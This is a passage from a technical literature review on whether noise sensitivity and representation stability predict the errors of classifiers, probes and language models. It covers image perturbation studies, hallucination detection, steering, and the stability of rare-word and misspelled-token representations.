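In another study of images, Ren and colleagues found that escape noise, the amount of hidden-layer noise needed to change a network's prediction, correlated strongly with two existing measures of how typical an image is. One of them, the consistency score, reflects how often networks correctly classify an image they haven't trained on. Images that were hard for other networks tended to need less noise. But this comparison concerns an image's general difficulty, not whether the perturbed network misclassified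 it, and it did not include the margin as a competing predictor.

### Why flips added so little

Kalita and Singh prove that a prediction can flip only if

score gap ≤ √2 × (distance moved by the list of class scores)

Suppose the top two scores are 3 and 1, a gap of 2. To flip the prediction, a perturbation has to close that gap, and the shortest way is to lower the first score by 1 and raise the second by 1. This moves the scores a distance of √2, so the gap is √2 times the distance.

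Whether an image flips therefore depends on its score gap and its movement. The gap is already known from the original image, so flips can add information about errors only if incorrect predictions tend to move differently from correct predictions with the same original scores.

To check this, they sorted the images in each run into ten bands by score gap and looked for differences within each band. The distance moved had an average AUROC of 0.515 and was above 0.5 in only 37 of 84 runs. Label stability did slightly better, at 0.535. Adding both measures to a statistical model that already used the score gap raised its AUROC by 0.003.

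This is a serious problem for the claim because the distance measures movement in the class scores. The linear layer had already removed any movement in the representation that could not affect the classification, so such movement can't explain the failure. Kalita and Singh also measured how far the last hidden representation moved in a separate set of 14 networks trained directly on CIFAR-10. That distance also predicted errors on ordinary images less well than the probability of the top class did.

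Perturbed copies were more useful for improving the prediction. On the same 14 networks, averaging the predicted probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies gave an AUROC of 0.939 for detecting errors, compared with 0.920 for the original probability. The average gives a better estimate of the probabilities, but it doesn't measure how much the predictions vary between copies.

The inequality also allows a cheap guarantee against flips:

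1. Perturb a sample of unlabelled images and record √2 times the largest score movement for each one.
2. Find the value that only about 5% of the sample exceeds.
3. Certify a new image if its score gap is larger than that value.

If the new images are like the sample, at most 5% of them will be certified and then flip. The share never exceeded 0.3% in the 84 runs. Certified images were classified with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the rest. However, few images may qualify. On average 23% did, but only 1.2% did for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The high accuracy comes from selecting images with large score gaps, so it is not evidence that instability itself finds errors.

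### Corrupted and attacked images

Instability was more useful when the classifier's confidence was distorted. On photos with heavy added noise, the 14 CIFAR-10 networks were overconfident, with an average confidence 38 percentage points above their accuracy. On these photos, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the score gap's.

The blurred copy was the most informative. A consistency score that used only this copy had an AUROC of 0.878 on noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the score gap. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A similar test for a text probe might be to correct a message's spelling and see whether the prediction changes.

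Consistency is harder to combine with confidence when a system has to handle unknown problems. Kalita and Singh found that consistency raised the AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when they fitted the combination on labelled examples of the same corruption, but by only 0.002 when they fitted it on other families of corruption, such as blur and weather effects.

The consistency score had its largest advantage on adversarial attacks, which alter an image's pixels to cause a mistake. With very small alterations, it separated attacked from ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.83. The probability of the top class had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than chance, because the attack made the network confident in the wrong answer. The distance moved by the last hidden representation was better than either, at 0.91. Movement of the representation was therefore a good warning sign of an attack, but this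 test did not measure whether it also identifies ordinary errors.

An attacker who knows about the check can avoid it, but these attacks rarely change the prediction. Kalita and Singh also ran somewhat larger attacks designed to keep the wrong prediction stable under the six alterations. When the attacks put the most weight on stability, detection fell to an AUROC of 0.09, so the attacked images looked more stable than ordinary ones. Only 6% of these attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% of attacks that ignored stability.

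### Stable mistakes on rare classes

A classifier can be wrong on many inputs and still be stable, as the results on retinal scans show. Images of drusen, small deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training set but a quarter of the test set. One frozen network with a linear layer recognised only 12% of the drusen images in the test set, and its wrong predictions for them were as stable as its other predictions.

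To test whether the shortage of training examples could cause this, Kalita and Singh cut the training images of birds and cats in CIFAR-10 to 2% of their usual number and left the test set balanced. The share of birds and cats that the classifier recognised fell from 77% to 9%, but their label stability fell only from 0.87 to 0.82, so a perturbation test would barely have detected the classifier's failure on these two classes.

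Across all the models trained on retinal scans, adjusting the class scores for the true class frequencies raised the share of drusen images recognised from 14% to 53%. The information needed to recognise these images was therefore at least partly available, but the boundary was in the wrong place for the test data. A misplaced boundary produces errors on one side of it, and many of the misclassified inputs can be far enough from the boundary that small perturbations don't change their predicted class.

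### Rounding errors and diverging text

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how often rounding changed the predictions of language-model probes. A server usually processes several texts in one batch, and the batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. Khatri varied the batch size and number format for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes, which were either linear or small neural networks, classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not.

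At the end of the prompt, the two runs had processed identical text, so only rounding could make their representations differ. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size typically moved a representation by about 1% of its length. Across all changes of batch size and format, 0.076% of the probes' predictions changed, about one in 1,300.

Changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed 0.14% of probe predictions but 2.1% of the first tokens that the models generated. Khatri attributes the difference to the probes usually separating their two classes by a wide margin, while a model choosing among about 100,000 tokens often gives its top candidates almost equal scores.

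A different token leads to a different continuation, so the two runs could then diverge. When the probes read the representation of a generated token, most changed predictions came from texts on which this had happened:

| Token the probe reads | Predictions changed, same generated tokens | Predictions changed, different generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5th generated token | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 0.13% | 7.48% |
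| 20th generated token | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Khatri concludes that the only predictions that changed were the few within rounding distance of the boundary. This is plausible for the prompt, but the evidence is indirect because the study did not break the changes down by margin. The conclusion rests partly on AUROC, which hardly moved. AUROC can stay the same even when individual scores change greatly, for example if one spam message drops from a high score to a low one while another does the reverse. The correlation of 0.961 between the two runs' scores at the 20th token is better evidence that large changes were uncommon. However, most of the changed predictions at that token followed a change of text, so rounding distance is not the right scale for judging how close they were to the boundary.

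At the 20th token, the probes were about 88% accurate whether or not the texts' continuations matched, with a gap of only 0.11 percentage points between the two groups. Yet predictions changed 86 times as often in the group whose continuations differed. A large change between runs was therefore a good sign that a prediction might flip, but did not indicate that it was wrong.

The earlier equation relating disagreement to error shows how this is possible. The flips changed which texts the probes got wrong without changing how many. Both groups had an error rate of about 12% in each run. Where the text stayed the same, almost all of these errors must have occurred in both runs. Where the text differed, the probes must have been wrong in both runs on about 6% of texts, only in the first run on roughly another 6%, and only in the second on roughly another 6%.

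These averages cover several models, probes and tasks, so they could hide a relationship in some of them. The perturbation was also unusual, since a tiny difference in arithmetic produced a large difference in the text that the probe read. Typos in a user's message might have more to do with how hard the message is to classify than this perturbation does.

### Agreement between parts of a representation

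Some researchers use "stability" for a property that involves no noise at all. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, proposes a measure called Shesha, which tests whether different parts of a representation give the same picture of which inputs are similar. It works as follows:

1. Take the representations of many inputs and split their coordinates at random into two halves.
2. In each half, compute the cosine distance between every pair of inputs.
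3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances.
4. Repeat with 30 random splits and average the results.

Suppose that the distances A–B, A–C and B–C between three inputs are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 in one half, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9 in the other. B and C are furthest apart in both halves, but the order of the other two pairs is reversed, so the correlation is 0.5.

Raju tested whether this predicts how much a linear probe depends on the coordinates it receives. For each of 170 vision models and six image datasets, he trained 100 probes, each on a random half of the coordinates. Probe variability is the standard deviation of their accuracies. He also measured task alignment with LogME, which estimates how well a linear model could predict a dataset's labels from a representation.

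The table gives the correlations between Shesha and probe variability. The partial correlation is calculated after removing the part of each measure that LogME can predict. A negative value means more stable representations had less variable probes.

| Dataset | Raw correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.29 | −0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.34 | −0.51 |
| DTD (textures) | −0.41 | −0.37 |
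| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.69 | −0.45 |
| Oxford Pets | −0.12 | −0.35 |
| Flowers-102 | +0.38 | +0.09 |

Without controls, the relationship between stability and variability differed between datasets and had the opposite sign for flowers. After controlling for task alignment, higher stability went with lower variability on five of the six datasets. Task alignment predicted variability more consistently, with partial correlations between −0.51 and −0.94 after controlling for Shesha.

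DINOv2, a family of image models from Meta, had the lowest stability of 36 model families on Flowers-102 but also the lowest probe variability. It also had the highest task alignment, so almost any half of its coordinates contained enough information to tell the flowers apart.

Probe variability can be zero even when the probes make many errors, for example if a hundred probes all have an accuracy of 60%. Shesha gives one value for a whole set of inputs, so it cannot identify the ones a probe gets wrong. It also did not predict resistance to noisy images. On CIFAR-100 it had almost no relationship with how much LogME fell when the images were corrupted, and on CIFAR-10 LogME fell slightly more for the more stable models.

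Shesha's dependence on the choice of coordinates is another reason not to expect it to predict the errors of an ordinary probe. Rotating all the representations together changes their coordinates but not the distances between them. In one demonstration, such a rotation lowered Shesha from 0.903 to nearly zero. A linear probe that reads every coordinate would make the same predictions after the rotation if its weights were rotated in the same way.

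### Stability and steering

A second study, *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026), uses labels in its measure of stability. Raju tested whether stability predicts how well steering works in models that turn sentences into vectors. Steering means adding a vector to a model's representations to change its behaviour. He trained a linear probe on each model's vectors, pushed the vectors in both directions along the probe's weights, and recorded the largest drop in the probe's accuracy.

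He compared the original version of Shesha with a task-aligned version, which correlates the distances between sentences with an ideal pattern in which sentences with the same label are close and sentences with different labels are far apart. The correlations with steering success were:

| Task | Number of models | Original Shesha | Task-aligned Shesha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences about sentiment | 69 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
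| Film reviews (SST-2) | 35 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 35 | 0.35 | 0.97 |

Raju reports that neither 0.10 nor 0.35 was statistically significant, although 0.35 is borderline with 35 models. He thinks the result on artificial sentences was good because they varied mainly in sentiment, so their overall structure happened to match the task. Real sentences differ in many other ways, and a representation can capture those differences consistently without separating the labels well.

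The steering test is weaker than it sounds because it measured a probe's accuracy, not the text a model wrote. If a push is large enough to move every sentence to the same side of the boundary, accuracy on a balanced two-class task falls to 50%. The drop then depends only on how accurate the probe was initially. This may be why the Fisher discriminant, a standard measure of class separation, had correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 on the same tasks. Task-aligned Shesha still had partial correlations of 0.62 to 0.76 after Raju controlled for two measures of separation, so it may contain some information that those measures don't.

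*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses actual noise sensitivity in a similar role. At each layer, it adds a random perturbation 1% as long as the representation and measures how strongly later computations amplify it. This amplification is one of three diagnostics for choosing a layer, but the paper identifies the main predictor as linear accessibility, which is roughly how well a linear readout can recover the concept at that layer.

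### Total movement and relevant movement

These results suggest that total movement is a poor guide partly because most of it may be irrelevant to the probe. Even the size of a change to the input can be misleading. In Kalita and Singh's experiment, JPEG compression changed the pixels of CIFAR-10 images about half as much as brightening did, but it flipped 21.7% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightening.

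There is some evidence of the same problem with typos. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) studies errors in jamo, the letters of the Korean alphabet. It compares two directions in a model's representations. The first runs from the average representation of clean questions the model answered correctly to the average of clean questions it got wrong. The second runs from the same starting point to the average of questions with typos. The representations of questions with typos shifted along the second direction whether or not the model answered the questions correctly.

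A large shift could therefore indicate typos in a question without indicating a wrong answer. But the comparison covers the model's answers, not a probe's predictions. The researchers also built one axis of their plot from the typo direction, so the plot was bound to show a shift along that axis on average. It does not show how far typos move a representation along any particular probe's weights.

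Measuring only the movement along w would predict flips better, but not necessarily errors, since the movement of the class scores added almost nothing to the score gap in predicting errors on clean images. In text, instability could improve on the margin only if noise moved misclassified inputs along w differently from correctly classified inputs with the same margin. Typos could have this effect, but it needs to be tested on individual messages.

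## Does noise sensitivity reveal the language model's own errors?

Adding noise inside a language model helps somewhat to detect its wrong answers, but the gain over asking the same question several times is often small, and some wrong answers hardly change under noise. A wrong answer by the model differs from a wrong prediction by a probe. Studies of wrong answers are still relevant to the claim about probes, because they have most directly tested whether noise identifies individual mistakes in text. The two kinds of error are also related when a probe is used to predict whether the model's answer is correct.

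### Adding noise while the model answers

A common way to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but incorrect answers, is to sample several answers to one question and treat disagreement as a warning. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, add a second source of randomness:

1. Draw a vector of random numbers between 0 and a small maximum, such as 0.07.
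2. Add it to the MLP activations in roughly the top third of the layers, using the same vector for every token of one answer.
3. Sample the answer at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is.
4. Repeat with new noise until there are ten answers.
5. Compute the answer entropy, −Σ p·log p, where p is the share of the ten that give a particular final answer.

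The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.61 if they split seven to three, and 2.30 if they all differ. The reasoning is that each noise vector produces a slightly different model, and these variants should agree on a question if the original model has learned the answer.

Noise raised the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers on all three datasets. These are averages over six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters:

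| Dataset | Sampling alone | Sampling with noise |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.699 | 0.719 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.752 | 0.763 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that maths gained most because uncertainty accumulates over a chain of reasoning. They tuned the size of the noise on validation data for each model and dataset, which requires knowing the correct answers. When they used one relative noise level for all three datasets on Llama-3.2-3B, the gain on maths fell from 0.062 to 0.034.

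The noise seems to improve detection in a way that ordinary sampling does not. On GSM8K, adding noise at a temperature of 0.8 improved detection, but raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 did not. Disturbing the input was less useful on GSM8K. Shuffling the worked examples in the prompt changed Llama-3.2-3B's AUROC on maths from 0.765 to 0.761, although it helped slightly on the other two datasets.

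### Finding the step that went wrong

Adding noise to the input embeddings can help locate a mistake within a long answer. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a question and the model's whole response, then measured how much each token's log-probability varied.

In one puzzle about players swapping positions, Llama wrongly put Claire at left midfield instead of right. Under noise, the probability of "left" fell from 77% to 70%, and that of "right" rose from 22% to 30%. Noise hardly changed the probability of "At", the first word of a later sentence, although it was only 25%. "After" or "Now" would have worked equally well, so the low probability reflected a choice of wording, not doubt about the answer.

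When each method flagged 10% of a response, sensitivity to random noise located the first wrong step in 28% to 40% of faulty responses, depending on the model and task. Flagging the least probable tokens located it in 15% to 27%. Noise sensitivity also did better than the best rival method in all six combinations of model and task, but in four of them the lead was four percentage points or less, which is within the margin of error. All of these responses were known to contain a mistake, so the test measured only how well each method located it.

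### Wrong answers that do not change

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. The paper tests semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This failure partly follows from the definition, since answers that all have the same meaning get the lowest possible entropy.

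Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models can hallucinate with high certainty even on questions they can answer correctly.

Probes were also worse at detecting self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict from hidden states whether an answer was correct. When tested on the dataset they were trained on, these probes had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.96 for inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 for self-consistent ones. The claim about instability would suggest the opposite, that these probes would be more likely to misjudge the model's less stable mistakes.

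Adding a probe on a second language model's hidden states did improve the detection of self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

### Comparing gradients instead of answers

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, argue that noise can expose a stable error if one measures something other than the answer. Their method, Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity (EPGS), uses the loss, −Σ log p(token), which is low when the model gives its own answer a high probability. They picture the loss as a landscape over all possible settings of the model's weights, and hypothesise that a well-supported fact lies in a wide, flat valley and a memorised error in a narrow, steep one. The model can be equally confident in both cases.

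The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each weight. EPGS compares two gradients:

1. The model answers a question such as "Who directed Inception?"
2. A separate program finds the key entity in the answer, "Christopher Nolan", and masks the other words so that they don't count towards the loss.
3. The method computes g, the gradient of this loss for the weights in the last transformer block.
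4. It adds Gaussian noise to the question's embeddings and computes the gradient again for the same answer, giving g′.
5. The score is S = |g| · (1 − cos(g, g′)), and a higher score suggests an error.

If g = (3, 4) and g′ = (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the score is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. If the noise rotates the gradient by 90°, to (−4, 3), the score is 5.

EPGS had the highest AUROC of seven methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets, with values from 0.69 to 0.97. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B it scored 0.813, compared with 0.708 for semantic entropy. Liew and colleagues then kept only the questions on which five sampled answers closely agreed in meaning:

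| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Best rival | EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.687 | 0.698 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.584 | 0.622 | 0.737 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.612 | 0.675 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.663 | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.592 | 0.664 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.766 |

EPGS came first every time, but its lead over the best rival was large only on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Semantic entropy also did better than chance, so these answers probably still varied more than the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

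The results also depend on how answers are graded. The figures above use an automatic measure of how close an answer is in meaning to the reference answer. When the researchers used word overlap instead, on the full datasets, EPGS came first in only 6 of 12 combinations and lost on SQuAD with all three models. They attribute this to word overlap penalising correct paraphrases, which is plausible, but the size of EPGS's advantage remains uncertain.

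### Problems with the derivation

The theory behind EPGS assumes that the gradient g is zero at the model's current weights. It treats noise on the embeddings as equivalent to a small shift ν in the last block's weights, which gives

|g′| ≲ λ · |ν|

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and measures curvature in the steepest direction. If g really were zero, however, the score S would be zero for every answer. The method can work only because the assumption is false. Training lowers the average loss over an enormous amount of text, so there is no reason for the gradient to vanish on one particular question and answer.

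The inequality also gives only an upper limit, so g′ can be small even in a steep valley if ν points along the valley floor. The argument requires small noise, but the default noise was 14 times as long as the original embeddings for Llama-3-8B and 47 times as long for Mistral-7B.

Liew and colleagues checked the link with curvature directly. On 50 facts and 50 stable errors from TriviaQA, EPGS correlated with λ at 0.855, and λ was on average 2.5 times as large for the errors. This is better evidence than the derivation, but differences in confidence could produce both results. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and gives its choice a probability of p. As a function of the gap between their scores, the loss has a slope of size 1 − p and a curvature of p(1 − p). At p = 0.8 these are 0.2 and 0.16, and at p = 0.99 both are about 0.01. All 100 answers had probabilities above 80%,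 a range wide enough for such differences. The obvious control is the probability of the masked entity alone.

It is also unclear how much the noise contributes. Replacing it with an irrelevant sentence, "I just drank a coffee", gave an AUROC of 0.809 on TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.813 with noise. If noise 14 times as long as the embeddings erases the information in the question, much of the useful variation in S may come from |g|, which can be computed without noise.

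Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) tested a gradient-based score without noise in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. Combined with a simple measure of the model's uncertainty, it had the highest average AUROC, 0.63, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On TriviaQA it was near chance. That counts against a plain gradient as a general error detector, but this version used the whole answer and the gradient of the probability instead of the log-probability. A direct test would remove only the noise from EPGS and keep its masking and last block.

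An older objection to measures of sharpness is that rescaling a network's weights can make a valley steeper without changing any output. This seems less serious for EPGS, because it compares questions within one fixed model, so the scaling is the same for all of them. The researchers themselves raise a more practical concern, that EPGS may flag rare facts the model has memorised correctly.

### Large movements behind unchanged answers

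Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, altered images and asked vision-language models, which take both images and text, the same multiple-choice questions about them. They compared the movement of the final-layer representation with the typical distance between unrelated images. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the results included:

| Change to the image | Movement, relative to unrelated images | Answers changed |
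|---|---|---|
| Shifting it | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Rotating it | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| Adding text such as "Answer is X" | 77.7% | 19.2% |

The added text moved representations almost nine times as far as rotation did, but changed only about 1.6 times as many answers. About four in five answers stayed the same after the text was added.

The 77.7% figure needs some caution because it comes from the tokens of a freely written answer, so differences in wording add to the movement. The model could also read the text as an instruction, which makes it more than noise. Random letters changed only 6.4% of answers, and empty boxes changed 4.3%.

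The same experiment offers modest support for a link between changed answers and errors. Excluding images with added text, 4.7% of originally correct answers became wrong, while 6.4% of originally wrong answers became right. Some wrong answers presumably also changed to other wrong answers, so wrong answers were less stable overall. But this pattern did not hold between models. Qwen3-VL-4B was more accurate than the 2B version (65.4% against 61.7%), yet added text changed 27.0% of its answers.

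### Sensitivity, difficulty and confidence

A noise-sensitivity test is useful only if it adds information beyond the model's own confidence. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, combine the two. They push the final hidden state in the direction that lowers the chosen token's probability fastest and record, among other things, how far it must move before another token becomes the most likely. A trained classifier uses these measurements, along with the entropy before the perturbation and similar features, to predict whether the answer is correct.

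On multiple-choice exam questions, the classifier had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.83 across four models, matching or beating the two main competing methods. On open-ended versions, a competing method that fine-tunes the model did better for two of the four. The original entropy and the perturbation features both influenced the classifier's predictions. The output scores are a linear function of the final hidden state, so the distance that state must move before the top token changes is a kind of margin, measured in a chosen direction. The classifier's success therefore doesn't show that random noise would be equally informative.

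Adding noise during training can also improve a probe. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) describes probes trained partly on hidden states with added Gaussian noise. For Llama-2-7B, these probes had an area under the precision–recall curve (another measure of how well a score ranks cases) of 83.1% on TriviaQA, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary probe. On MMLU, the figures were 33.8% and 33.6%.

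In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) examined how sensitivity relates to difficulty. They wrote sets of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and used algebra software to verify that the detail can't affect the answer. In one set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly calculated a kinetic energy of 36 joules every time, but the probability it gave to that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 as the stated floor area of the laboratory rose from 10 to 80 m². The researchers called a set "sensitive" if the log-probability of the correct answer dropped by at least 0.5, as it did in half of the 140 labelled sets.

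A linear probe on the model's hidden states predicted which sets were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier that used only the entropy of the next-token probabilities reached 0.727. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe had no clear advantage. The probe's figure was also the best of 28 layers, so it is probably too high.

A probe trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly did just as well at predicting sensitivity, at 0.766. Sensitive problems therefore tended to be difficult, but the overlap was only partial. The correctness probe's score correlated with sensitivity at −0.346, and the sensitivity probe still reached 0.738 after Mishra and colleagues removed the part of its score that correctness could explain.

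## Are the representations of rare words less stable?

Whether the representations of rare words are less stable depends on what disturbs them. When researchers retrain static word vectors, rare words change more than common ones on average, although frequency is only part of the explanation. A one-letter typo probably changes common words more, at least at the mistyped word. In a language model's input, a common word is usually a single token, and a typo replaces it with unfamiliar pieces. A rare word is often already split into several tokens, and some of them can remain after the typo.

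### Word vectors that change with retraining

Most research on word frequency and stability is about how word vectors change between training runs of methods such as word2vec, which give a word the same vector in every context. Wendlandt and colleagues, whose tagging experiment linked unstable vectors to errors, trained word2vec ten times on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated text. Rare words kept fewer of their nearest neighbours between runs than common words did. Stability varied widely among words of medium frequency, and many words that occurred 100 to 200 times were unstable.

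They then fitted a regression to find which properties predicted the stability of 2,521 words. The full regression explained about 30% of the variation. It explained just as much without frequency, and frequency alone explained less than 1%. They concluded that frequency was not a major factor.

The regression probably understates the effect of frequency. It modelled stability as rising linearly with the number of occurrences, so an increase from 10 to 100 would barely change the predicted stability when other words occur tens of thousands of times. It also covered only words that appear in all seven text collections, which excludes the rarest. The features with the largest weights recorded how early a word first appears in the training text. Common words nearly always appear early, so these features may have carried much of the same information as frequency.

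Still, high frequency doesn't guarantee stability. Prepositions and punctuation marks are among the most common items in English text, but prepositions and similar words kept an average of 25% of their neighbours and punctuation marks 22%, compared with 47% for numerals.

Other studies give conflicting results on word frequency. Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, list one study that found medium-frequency words the least reliable and another that found them more stable than rare or common words. In their own experiments, they trained three word-embedding methods on four collections of 41 to 49 million tokens and sorted each vocabulary into five equal groups by frequency. Average stability rose with frequency, but stability varied widely within every group.

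The studies may disagree partly because they included different kinds of tokens. Borah and colleagues removed very common function words such as "the" before training, whereas Wendlandt and colleagues included prepositions and punctuation, which were unusually unstable. The earlier studies also used collections of very different sizes, including 34 million and 4.8 billion tokens, so "medium frequency" did not mean the same thing in each.

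Stability also depends on the training method. When Borah and colleagues compared the three methods word by word, fastText gave the most stable vector for 63% of words, GloVe for 24% and word2vec for 13%. FastText builds a word's vector partly from the word's letter sequences, so a rare word shares some of its vector with more common words. This may be why fastText's vectors depend less on the random start.

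### Few occurrences and inconsistent contexts

Word2vec adjusts a word's random starting vector whenever the word occurs. With a window of five words on each side, a word that occurs five times has at most 50 neighbouring words per pass through the text, while a word that occurs 5,000 times has up to 50,000. Many different vectors fit a rare word's few examples about equally well, so the random start has more influence on which one training reaches.

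Lee and Sun (2019), in *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings*, found that some rare medical terms have stable embeddings. They trained word2vec three times on 348,566 medical abstracts and measured stability as the share of a concept's ten nearest neighbours that the three runs had in common. "Anaesthesia procedure" occurred 10,377 times and "knee joint operation" 32 times, yet both had a stability of 0.8. Most concepts with more than 1,000 occurrences had a stability above 0.5, while those with fewer than 100 ranged from 0 to 1. Across all 25,491 concepts, the correlation between frequency and stability was only about 0.2.

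Their explanation is that a rare word can still have a stable vector if it always appears in similar company. To measure this, they used normalized entropy:

H = −Σ P(c)·log P(c) / log n

Here n is the number of different context words, and P(c) is the word c's share of the context. If four context words each make up 25% of the context, H is 1. If one makes up 85% and the other three make up 5% each, H is 0.42. The correlation between H and stability was −0.59 or −0.48, depending on how the text was prepared, so concepts with more varied contexts tended to be less stable. The correlations were −0.41 on news articles and −0.50 on Wikipedia abstracts.

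This plausibly explains the instability of prepositions and punctuation, which appear next to almost anything. But normalized entropy isn't as independent of frequency as Lee and Sun intended. When a word occurs only a few times, most of its context words appear just once, which pushes H towards 1 even if the contexts are on similar subjects. The correlation persisted among concepts with fewer than 100 occurrences, at −0.54 and −0.37, but frequency can still vary widely within that group, from five occurrences to 95, for example.

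### Rare tokens in transformers

Training also gives transformers fewer chances to adjust the embeddings of rare tokens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence of two consequences: weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights during training, harms rare tokens more than common ones, and rare words occupy less varied regions of the representation space of BERT, an older Google model. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) also found that a classifier identifying a word's context from its BERT vector made more mistakes on rare words.

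Unstable features also tend to be rarer in sparse autoencoders, which are tools that break a model's activations into a large number of features. Some of these features don't reappear when researchers train the autoencoder again from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. This resembles the pattern in retrained word vectors, but it concerns features rather than words, and the researchers retrained only the autoencoder, not the language model.

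Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how word rarity affects a transformer's sensitivity to input changes, in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*. Using a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, they replaced one token in each review with the token whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to it, then measured how far the review's representation moved at the embedding layer. They sorted the replaced tokens into ten bands by log frequency, with up to 50 sentences in each band. Replacing a rare token moved the representation further than replacing a common one.

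This is only weak evidence about how a model handles noise. At the embedding layer, attention has not yet mixed in information from the rest of the text, so the movement mostly reflects a token's distance from its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary. Conti and colleagues suggest that common tokens are more likely to have a close substitute. If so, replacing a rare token may also change the meaning of the sentence more, so a large movement would be appropriate. They followed some replacements through the later layers, where the differences mostly grew, but did not sort those results by frequency.

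How stable punctuation appears depends on the type of disturbance. Replacing a punctuation mark produced some of the smallest movements in Conti and colleagues' experiment, but punctuation marks had the least stable vectors of any word type when Wendlandt and colleagues compared training runs.

### One wrong letter, several new tokens

Typos add another complication because they change how the tokenizer splits a word. GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for "doctor". In *TokSuite*'s examples, the GPT-2 and GPT-4o tokenizers split the typo "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama-3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". None of these pieces is the original token, so the model has to recover the intended word from the fragments and the context.

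GPT-2 already splits the much rarer word "Dihydrogen" into "D", "ih", "yd" and "rogen". A typo near the end could leave the first pieces unchanged, although the tokenizer may sometimes move the earlier boundaries. *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) gives the example of "insubstantial", which consists of "ins", "ub", "stan" and "tial". The misspelling "insuubstantial" keeps all four pieces and adds a "u". By contrast, "tasty" is one token, and the misspelling "taaasty" is split into "ta", "aa" and "sty".

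Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024), in *Semantics or spelling?*, tested this on 68,725 words of more than three letters from Wikipedia articles. They replaced one random letter in each word and gave both versions to models from the BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa, XLNet and BLOOM families. They then averaged the final-layer vectors of each version's tokens and compared the two averages.

Words that were originally a single token were the least stable. When the models saw each word on its own, the Spearman correlation between the coordinates of the two versions was between 0.2 and 0.5 for these words. With 100 words of real context, it averaged about 0.5. For words with the most tokens, it approached 1. Context raised the correlation noticeably for BERT and XLNet but had almost no effect on BLOOM, RoBERTa and the larger versions of GPT-2.

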